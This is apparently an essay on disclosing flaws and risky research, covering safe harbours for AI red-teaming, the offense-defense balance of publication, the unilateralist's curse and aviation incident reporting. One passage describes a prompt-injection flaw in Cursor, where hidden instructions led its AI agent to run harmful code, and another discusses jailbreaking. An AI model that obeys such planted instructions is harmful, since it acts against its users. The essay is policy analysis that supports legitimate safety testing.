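Researchers who look for flaws in software often have most to fear from the company that made it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, mention legal threats and lawsuits against academics going back to at least 2001. In the United States, a company could sue under a law against unauthorised access to computers or one against breaking digital locks. A researcher who reported a flaw and got no answer, or a threat, could publish the flaw to embarrass the company into fixing it, but this also alerted criminals to it.

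Coordinated vulnerability disclosure gives each side something it wants. Suppose a researcher finds that an online shop's website reveals customers' addresses. The researcher tells the shop privately, and its engineers confirm the problem, fix it and tell the researcher, who then publishes. If the shop does nothing for an agreed period, usually about 90 days, the researcher may publish anyway, so the shop still has reason to fear embarrassment.

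Many companies now offer a bug bounty, which is a payment for reporting a flaw, or a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against anyone who follows the rules. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy against charging people for good-faith security research. The same year HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for others, introduced a standard safe harbour for its customers. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* does not protect anyone who looks for flaws in order to extort money.

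The best figures on how security researchers disclose vulnerabilities come from *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* (2016), a survey of 414 researchers in 51 countries organised through the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. Of these, 92% generally coordinated with the software's maker or went through a third party, 4% usually went straight to the public, and 4% usually told nobody. 60% gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company, so most of the researchers with this concern still generally coordinated.

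Respondents complained more about being ignored. While 95% expected the company to tell them when it had fixed the problem, only 58% had received such a message. More than a quarter had published a flaw because the company missed a deadline, and another 20% had considered it. Only 15% expected to be paid. The organisers had recruited respondents through the press, social media and their own contacts, and they expected the sample to favour people already familiar with disclosure, so the true share who coordinated was probably below 92%. Researchers who had left the field because of a lawsuit were also unlikely to answer.

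### Protection for people who test AI

Security researchers usually look for ways into a system. People who test AI also try to make a model produce something it should refuse, such as instructions for a weapon, and most companies' terms of service forbid this. In March 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that companies should protect this kind of research too. They knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended one of them, the artist Reid Southen, who had shown that its image generator would produce close copies of existing pictures. Its terms warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

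They asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend those people's accounts and would offer an appeal if it did. Researchers may need their accounts for all their other work on that model. The proposal would also stop a company from deciding by itself what counts as good faith, as Anthropic and Meta then did. It would not protect anyone who broke the criminal law.

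Some researchers reportedly shared findings only with close contacts or chose tamer subjects to avoid trouble. These accounts draw on personal experience and informal conversations among people who had kept testing, so they can't show how many others stopped.

After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although the wording left some doubt about what it covered. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, another version of the proposal, adds that Cohere allowed people to attack its models for testing but made no explicit legal promise. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointed out that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding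 Third-Party AI Research* still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) made the widest count in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examining 264 companies that build AI products, as of August 2025.

| Policy | Share of the 264 companies |
|---|---|
| No public way to report a flaw | 36% |
| Some way to report a flaw | 64% |
| Pays for reports | 40% |
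| Policy mentions AI flaws | 18% |

The 18% whose policies mentioned AI were 48 companies, and about two-thirds of them offered some form of safe harbour. Only 18% of the policies that did not mention AI offered it. Companies that had thought about AI flaws were much more likely to promise protection, but they were a small minority, and many of them protected only conventional security research.

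In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced a safe harbour for AI testing. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, exempt it from some of their terms of service and support the tester if somebody else sues. The safe harbour covers only systems the company owns or controls. HackerOne named Anthropic as a customer but did not name any company that had adopted the safe harbour. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control. OpenAI chose the members of its own network of testers and commissioned their work. Anthropic supported researchers' right to publish flaws but asked them to give notice and agree on the timing.

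Anthropic has also given safety researchers free use of its models, typically worth $1,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). By autumn 2026 it and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, although Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the evaluators' independence. A company that chooses its testers can get expert advice and keep its secrets, but it has little reason to choose its harshest critics. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute also criticizes companies' safety plans for sometimes lacking truly independent audits.

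Some testers never ask for protection because they don't know whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that many researchers had never heard of the ones OpenAI and Anthropic run. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously. If a trick works on several companies' models, the finder has to fill in a different form for each. Some people post such tricks on social media instead. The team built a shared form that can send one report to several organisations, with help from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This cooperation may prevent some careless disclosures that would otherwise look like defiance.

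Companies accepted reports of some flaws much more readily than others. In the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, every company that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports about it. Only three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its safety rules, did the same. Google said that preventing it completely might be impossible, and OpenAI said that such problems are not separate faults it can fix directly. Anthropic was more hopeful and offered bounties for jailbreaks. The disagreement matters for coordinated disclosure, which gives companies time to fix a flaw, because some AI flaws may not be fixable.

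### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) noticed in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that people arguing over GPT-2 kept borrowing ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who copied the model, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw. Richard Socher of Salesforce first criticised OpenAI because he thought such models were harmless. When his own team released one, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued, as security researchers do, that people needed access to them to build defences.

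Shevlane and Dafoe thought these ideas fitted software better than AI. Publishing something dangerous can help both attackers and defenders, and they asked which side gains more. The answer depends largely on whether a fix exists and how quickly it can reach everyone who needs it. It also depends on whether attackers would have found the result on their own, in which case publication helps them little.

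Software usually does well on all three counts. Engineers can often repair a flaw within weeks, many programs update themselves over the internet, and new flaws are common enough that criminals find plenty without help. AI often imitates people, and its misuse then exploits ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the example of a gang that faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. No software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice, and the world would be worse in other ways if they did stop.

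They also did not think better detection would solve the problem. Grover's makers could detect its fake articles, but anyone with the detector could discard the articles it caught and publish the rest. A program to detect fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls.

An earlier dispute with locksmiths had already shown that one field's disclosure habits can suit another badly. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility. A software company could have fixed such a flaw by sending out a patch, but fixing this one would have meant replacing locks by hand all over the world.

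Cursor, a program that uses AI to write code, had a flaw that let an attacker hide instructions in text its AI agent would read, and so get the agent to run harmful code. Piao and colleagues note that Cursor fixed the flaw, although its disclosure policy did not mention AI.

| | The flaw in Cursor | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a fix exist? | Yes, a change to the program | Only in part, through detection |
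| How fast can it spread? | As fast as users update | Slowly, since websites and readers must adapt |
| Would attackers have got there anyway? | Probably, because this type of attack was well known | Some governments could have, but most spammers would have had to wait months |

Publishing the Cursor flaw after it was fixed gave attackers little except a chance against users who had not updated, and it helped makers of similar programs see what to check. But the fix closed only one route. Other hidden instructions might still mislead the model, and that weakness is much harder to fix. A flaw in an AI product can therefore be partly a software problem and partly the hard-to-fix kind that worried Shevlane and Dafoe.

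GPT-2 fits Shevlane and Dafoe's argument, because publishing it probably helped people who wanted to flood the internet with text more than it helped those trying to stop them. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full model, but this is consistent with their argument, since publication can favour attackers without helping them do much damage. Shevlane and Dafoe also left out the other benefits of openness, such as faster science, which might outweigh a small risk.

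Their test also rules out one popular defence of publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They advised researchers to ask instead what they would want the whole field to decide, which is close to what Buck Shlegeris told Connor Leahy.

The contrast between AI and software is less clear for the hacking models of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview is dangerous mainly because it can exploit flaws in programs, and engineers can usually repair those. This is a good reason to let defenders use such a model early, as Anthropic did, but a much weaker reason to publish its weights. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep looking for new flaws, and could attack organisations that are slow to update.

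## Whether hostility drives risky work into secrecy

Some people who test AI models for flaws share their findings only with close contacts because they fear trouble with the companies. If people doing riskier work reason the same way, an angry response to one announcement could make the next project more dangerous, because the researchers would carry it out without telling anyone.

This argument has four premises:

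1. Researchers anticipate how others will respond to a disclosure.
2. Hostility adds more to the cost of disclosing risky work than to the cost of doing it.
3. Researchers can keep the work secret.
4. Projects are safer when outsiders know about them, because outsiders can correct mistakes.

Fear of hostility could keep researchers from disclosing risky work even where most disclosures get a friendly reception, because they may expect more hostility than they would meet, as Connor Leahy did. But this argument assumes that researchers anticipate the response, and people absorbed in a project often give little thought to how it will look.

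Critics mostly condemn risky work itself, but in practice their anger falls mainly on researchers who admit to it, because critics can only punish what they know about. A researcher who tells nobody escapes that anger for as long as the secret lasts. Projects that colleagues refuse in advance to join are a partial exception. Many said they would refuse to work on autonomous weapons, for example, and even a secretive employer has trouble hiring for that.

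Secrecy is much easier for some researchers than for others. Academics build careers on publications, so one who conceals a project loses most of its benefit. In a large company, hundreds of people may know about a project, and any of them might talk. But a company can profit from a model without describing it, and a small team with its own money has little need to tell anyone. He Jiankui's confidants kept quiet about his work until journalists reported it. Academics can also publish risky work but leave their worries about misuse out of the paper.

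### A model of the choice

A simple model shows how these losses interact. Suppose a project is worth V to a researcher, who loses H to hostility if they disclose it. If they conceal it, others discover it with probability q and the researcher then loses K, so the average loss from concealment is qK. The researcher gains V − H by disclosing, V − qK by concealing and nothing by abandoning the project. A researcher who picks the best option will disclose if H is below both qK and V, conceal if qK is below both H and V, and abandon the project if H and qK both exceed V.

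In these examples V is 10 and K is 15.

| Hostility (H) | Chance of discovery (q) | Cost of concealment (qK) | Gain from disclosing | Gain from concealing | The author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | conceals |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 8 | 7 | discloses |
| 12 | 0.9 | 13.5 | −2 | −3.5 | gives up |

Severe hostility ends the project in the last example only because discovery is so likely. If H were 12 and q still 0.2, the author would conceal the project and gain 7. With K at 15, no amount of hostility ends the project unless the chance of discovery is above two in three. Severe hostility therefore leads researchers to conceal risky work unless the secret would be hard to keep, in which case they drop the work.

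The model treats K as fixed, but people who would be angry about a disclosed project would probably also be angry if they discovered a hidden one. Suppose an author whose project is discovered loses H, plus a further 11 for having hidden it. With q at 0.2, the author now conceals whenever H is above 2.75, which is much the same as before. With q at 0.5, the author never conceals, however hostile people are, because disclosing is better when H is below 10 and giving up is better above that.

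The model leaves out several other things. Disclosure can bring credit, help, staff and investors, which would offset some of the hostility. For an academic, a secret project is worth less. Real authors have to guess H and q, may fear a public row more than the average damage to them would justify, and may care about the harm they could do. They can also disclose part of a project.

The model also covers only what the author does, not how dangerous it is for anyone else. Suppose, using invented figures, that a disclosed project has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident and a concealed one has a 5% chance. If hostility rises, each author who hides a project instead of disclosing it adds three percentage points of risk, and each author who gives up the project removes two. Hostility then raises the total risk only if more than two authors hide their projects for every three who give up.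 All four premises could therefore be true and the conclusion still false if enough authors give up, and nobody has counted how many do either.

### Ten groups deciding alone

A group that keeps its project secret also decides alone whether the result is safe to release. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* why this is dangerous even when everyone means well.

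Suppose ten groups could each release the same dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one group releases the model. For N groups that each misjudge with probability p, the probability of a release is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which rises toward 1 as N grows.

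The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much. In both cases the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, even if the average estimate is sensible. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it works, and each had kept the mechanism secret. The staff of the magazine *The Progressive* pieced it together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy let a small elite make policy without public scrutiny. It may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake, but one magazine's decision was enough to reveal what four governments had kept secret.

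Real groups' mistakes are not fully independent. Ten laboratories that read the same papers may overlook the same danger, and if they always agreed, the probability of a release would be only 10%. For language models, the probability is probably between 10% and the figure for fully independent mistakes.

A group that announces its plan before acting gives others a chance to correct any error. If the ten groups agreed to release the model only when at least six of them thought it safe, the probability of a mistaken release would fall from 65% to about 0.015%, assuming the same error rate. Researchers rarely hold formal votes, but a group gets some of the same protection if it announces its plan and takes objections seriously. Groups lose that protection when hostility drives them into secrecy.

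However, the protection depends on who answers. If each of the ten groups had a 70% chance of wrongly approving the release, the same vote would approve it 85% of the time, and the group that asked would become more confident. Most people who answered Leahy favoured release, and enthusiasts may be more likely to write in than doubters. An announcement can also show others that something is possible. If it raised the number of groups able to release the model from ten to twenty, each still deciding alone, the probability of a release would rise to 88%.

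Bostrom and colleagues give further reasons why talking first may not work: the groups may not know about each other, the information itself may be dangerous, and people often still disagree after sharing everything they know. They therefore suggest that a group should sometimes defer to the others in how it acts, whatever it privately believes. Under one version of this rule, a group goes ahead only if it thinks most of those able to do so would approve. The two Brown students who copied GPT-2 could have applied this rule without waiting for OpenAI to answer their emails.

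Groups can also correct for the curse by reasoning about it. If you alone want to go ahead, and others with similar information have held back, you are probably wrong. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating the curse as a flaw in collective action that affects all agents. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents could make this correction without communicating, but doubt that many people could do the calculation.

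Another objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Most of the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, presumably thought it wrong, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a fair vote on Ellsberg's leak might have included the public. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* is less sympathetic to the idea, and observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else.

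That complaint has some merit, because the same arithmetic applies to stopping projects. If any one critic can stop a project, the most alarmed critic decides the outcome, as the most optimistic developer does in the other case. Suppose any one of ten funders, hosts and suppliers could end a harmless project. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, the chance that at least one of them ends it is again 65%.

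Hostility also affects which groups continue the work. If it persuaded five of the original ten to stop, the probability of a release would fall from 65% to 41%. But the groups that care most about their colleagues' opinion would probably stop first, and the others may be more careless. If each of the remaining five had a 20% chance of misjudging the danger, the probability of a release would be 67%, slightly higher than with the original ten.

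### What outsiders can correct

The most careful examination of the remaining premise, that outsiders make a project safer, is in Bostrom's 2017 article on openness in AI development. Secrecy prevents outsiders from making a system safer, but it also prevents them from making it more powerful. Bostrom suggests two reasons why their help might benefit safety more. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about ability, because they get quicker and clearer feedback on whether a system works than on whether it is safe. Outsiders also have less to gain from a more powerful product, so they may put more of their effort into safety, which benefits everyone.

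However, openness can also make the competition closer, because sharing algorithms and code helps more developers catch up with the leader. Suppose the leader needs six months to build and test a way of controlling its system. With a long lead, it can pause development to do this, but if rivals are a few weeks behind, pausing means handing the lead to someone less careful. The same pressure discourages any safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable.

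Bostrom therefore reaches a separate verdict on each kind of openness.

| What developers share | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|
| Safety methods and known risks | Good, as long as little else leaks out with them |
| Goals, plans and how the project is governed | Generally good, because it builds trust |
| What systems can do and how fast they are improving | Mixed, since it helps society prepare but may speed up the race |
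| Science and source code | Good in the near term, but risky when very advanced AI is close |

Bostrom points out that if a developer tried to be open early on and close up later, competitors could no longer treat its openness as a promise to share the benefits, which was one of the main reasons for wanting openness.

These verdicts are tentative, and Bostrom reached them by reasoning about future systems, not by studying past projects. If they are right, the premise is strongest for developers who tell outsiders what they are planning and what might go wrong, and weakest for those who release the code. Critics could then reasonably respond harshly to the release of a dangerous model and kindly to an early warning. But a developer may not be able to tell in advance whether critics will see a disclosure as a warning or as a dangerous release.

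### Condemnation as a deterrent

People who defend condemnation can accept much of this and still think condemnation does more good than harm. Few laws cover risky AI research, so colleagues' disapproval is often the only thing that enforces a standard. Seeing someone lose their reputation over a reckless release gives other researchers a reason to be careful. If they never hear objections, they may conclude that nobody minds.

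Evidence on whether hostility drives risky work into secrecy is hard to find, because projects that researchers abandon under pressure and projects they successfully hide both leave almost nothing to observe. Earlier outcries over experiments on unwitting people did not stop the Zurich team, but nobody knows how many similar experiments other researchers quietly dropped.

The two sides disagree less if critics reserve their harshest response for people who conceal their work. In the model, this raises K without changing H. The author who faced hostility of 4 concealed the project because the expected penalty for concealment was only 3. If K rose from 15 to 25, that penalty would rise to 5, and the author would disclose. A regulator could set such penalties deliberately, but a research community can't easily do so, because hundreds of people decide separately how angry to be and can react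 only to the secrets they discover.

### What pilots reported once it was safer

Aviation regulators have dealt with this conflict between punishment and candour for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules for flying and punishes people who break them. According to the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969), many near collisions went unreported before 1968 because the people involved feared enforcement action. The agency then promised to take no action against anyone involved in a near collision reported to it.

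The FAA set up a broader reporting programme in 1975, after an airliner crashed into a Virginia mountain and killed 92 people. Eisenbraun (1980) recounts in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that most aviation organisations opposed the programme. They believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data that pilots and others supplied for the near-collision study. The FAA's promise of immunity was not enough, because the people who needed it didn't trust the agency.

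The FAA's solution was to hand the reports to NASA, which had no power to punish anyone. From April 1976, a NASA analyst would read each report, perhaps telephone the sender, then return the strip of paper with the sender's name and delete any other identifying details. The FAA also waived penalties for most unintentional violations. Eisenbraun says the system was soon receiving more than 5,000 reports a year, when its designers had expected 2,000. Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, counts more than 297,000 in just over 19 years and says over 70% of them involved human error. Reynard ran the system and so had an interest in its success, but these are large numbers for people volunteering their mistakes to a government agency.

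In 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, tried to end the waiver of penalties, arguing that it had destroyed the deterrent effect of enforcement. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 actions against airline pilots, but the waiver had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have broken a rule. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," Bond said. John Burton, a congressman who oversaw the agency, replied that more than a quarter of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA didn't check with NASA in time.

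The compromise limited the waiver to the person who reported an incident, where it had previously protected everyone involved. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current conditions. The violation must have been unintentional and must not have involved a crime or an accident, the person must have had no violation in the previous five years, and the report must be delivered or mailed to NASA within ten days. The FAA may still record that the person broke a rule.

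Reynard distinguishes between promising not to punish people for incidents they report and promising not to use their reports as evidence against them. Reynard thinks a reporting system might work without the first promise but not without the second. OpenAI has neither protection for its incident reports, since California's lawsuit against it quotes one of these reports.

Evidence from Danish aviation is similar. In 2001 Denmark made incident reporting compulsory but confidential, and promised not to prosecute anyone on the basis of a report. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* adds that breaking the confidentiality is an offence. A paper published by ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, found that reporting had clearly improved after two years.

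Dutch prosecutors, by contrast, brought a case against three air traffic controllers over a 1998 incident in Amsterdam. An airliner taking off in poor visibility had to brake because a jumbo jet was being towed across the runway. The court found the controllers partly to blame but did not punish them. Even so, Moxon reports that controllers then sent in half as many incident reports. This is the most direct evidence that hostility suppresses disclosure.

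The number of incident reports isn't a reliable measure of how safe flying is, though. After most American controllers lost their jobs in a strike in 1981, the FAA pointed to falling numbers of near-collision reports as proof that flying was still safe. Moore (1987) writes in *Aviation Safety* that a consumer group found the agency had left many reports out of its database. The FAA later raised its figure for 1984 from 299 to 589. Moore also notes that pilots decided for themselves what counted as a near collision, and that 1985 had the second-lowest number of mid-air collisions in 20 years although reports were rising. In Europe, an independent study reported by FlightGlobal found that air traffic safety had improved in every respect except incident reporting.

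Aviation is a good guide to how AI developers might treat accidents in their own systems, but a poor guide to whether they would announce a risky plan. An AI developer may be able to hide an entire project, while a pilot can hide a mistake but not the flight itself. Pilots also feared a regulator more than their colleagues' contempt. Finally, the American waiver excludes deliberate violations, and most of the AI work that colleagues condemn is deliberate.

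### Secrecy for other reasons

Researchers also keep work private when they don't particularly fear hostility. In November 2018 MIRI, an AI safety institute in Berkeley, announced that most of its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside the institute unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) gives several reasons for keeping research private. An idea that helps people control AI might also help them build more powerful AI, and it is hard to tell in advance which ideas will. For example, probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat, but researchers used it to develop the methods that can. MIRI also thought its half-formed ideas would take a lot of time to explain and be of little use to outsiders.

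Its researchers had noticed that they avoided whole lines of thought because the results might be dangerous to share. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea with colleagues and consider its dangers only before telling anyone else.

MIRI expected withholding research to set it back considerably, by making it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism from outside, and by losing it some chances to collaborate. According to the argument about hostility, anyone who works in secret suffers much the same losses. But MIRI at least said openly that it was withholding research.

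The policy also gives the argument some indirect support. MIRI remarked on how much mental effort researchers put into wondering how their work will look to other people, and it was not describing hostile people. They would presumably put in more if their audience might ridicule or punish the work. Still, a friendlier community would not have removed MIRI's main worry, because a colleague who welcomes a dangerous idea may also put it to use.
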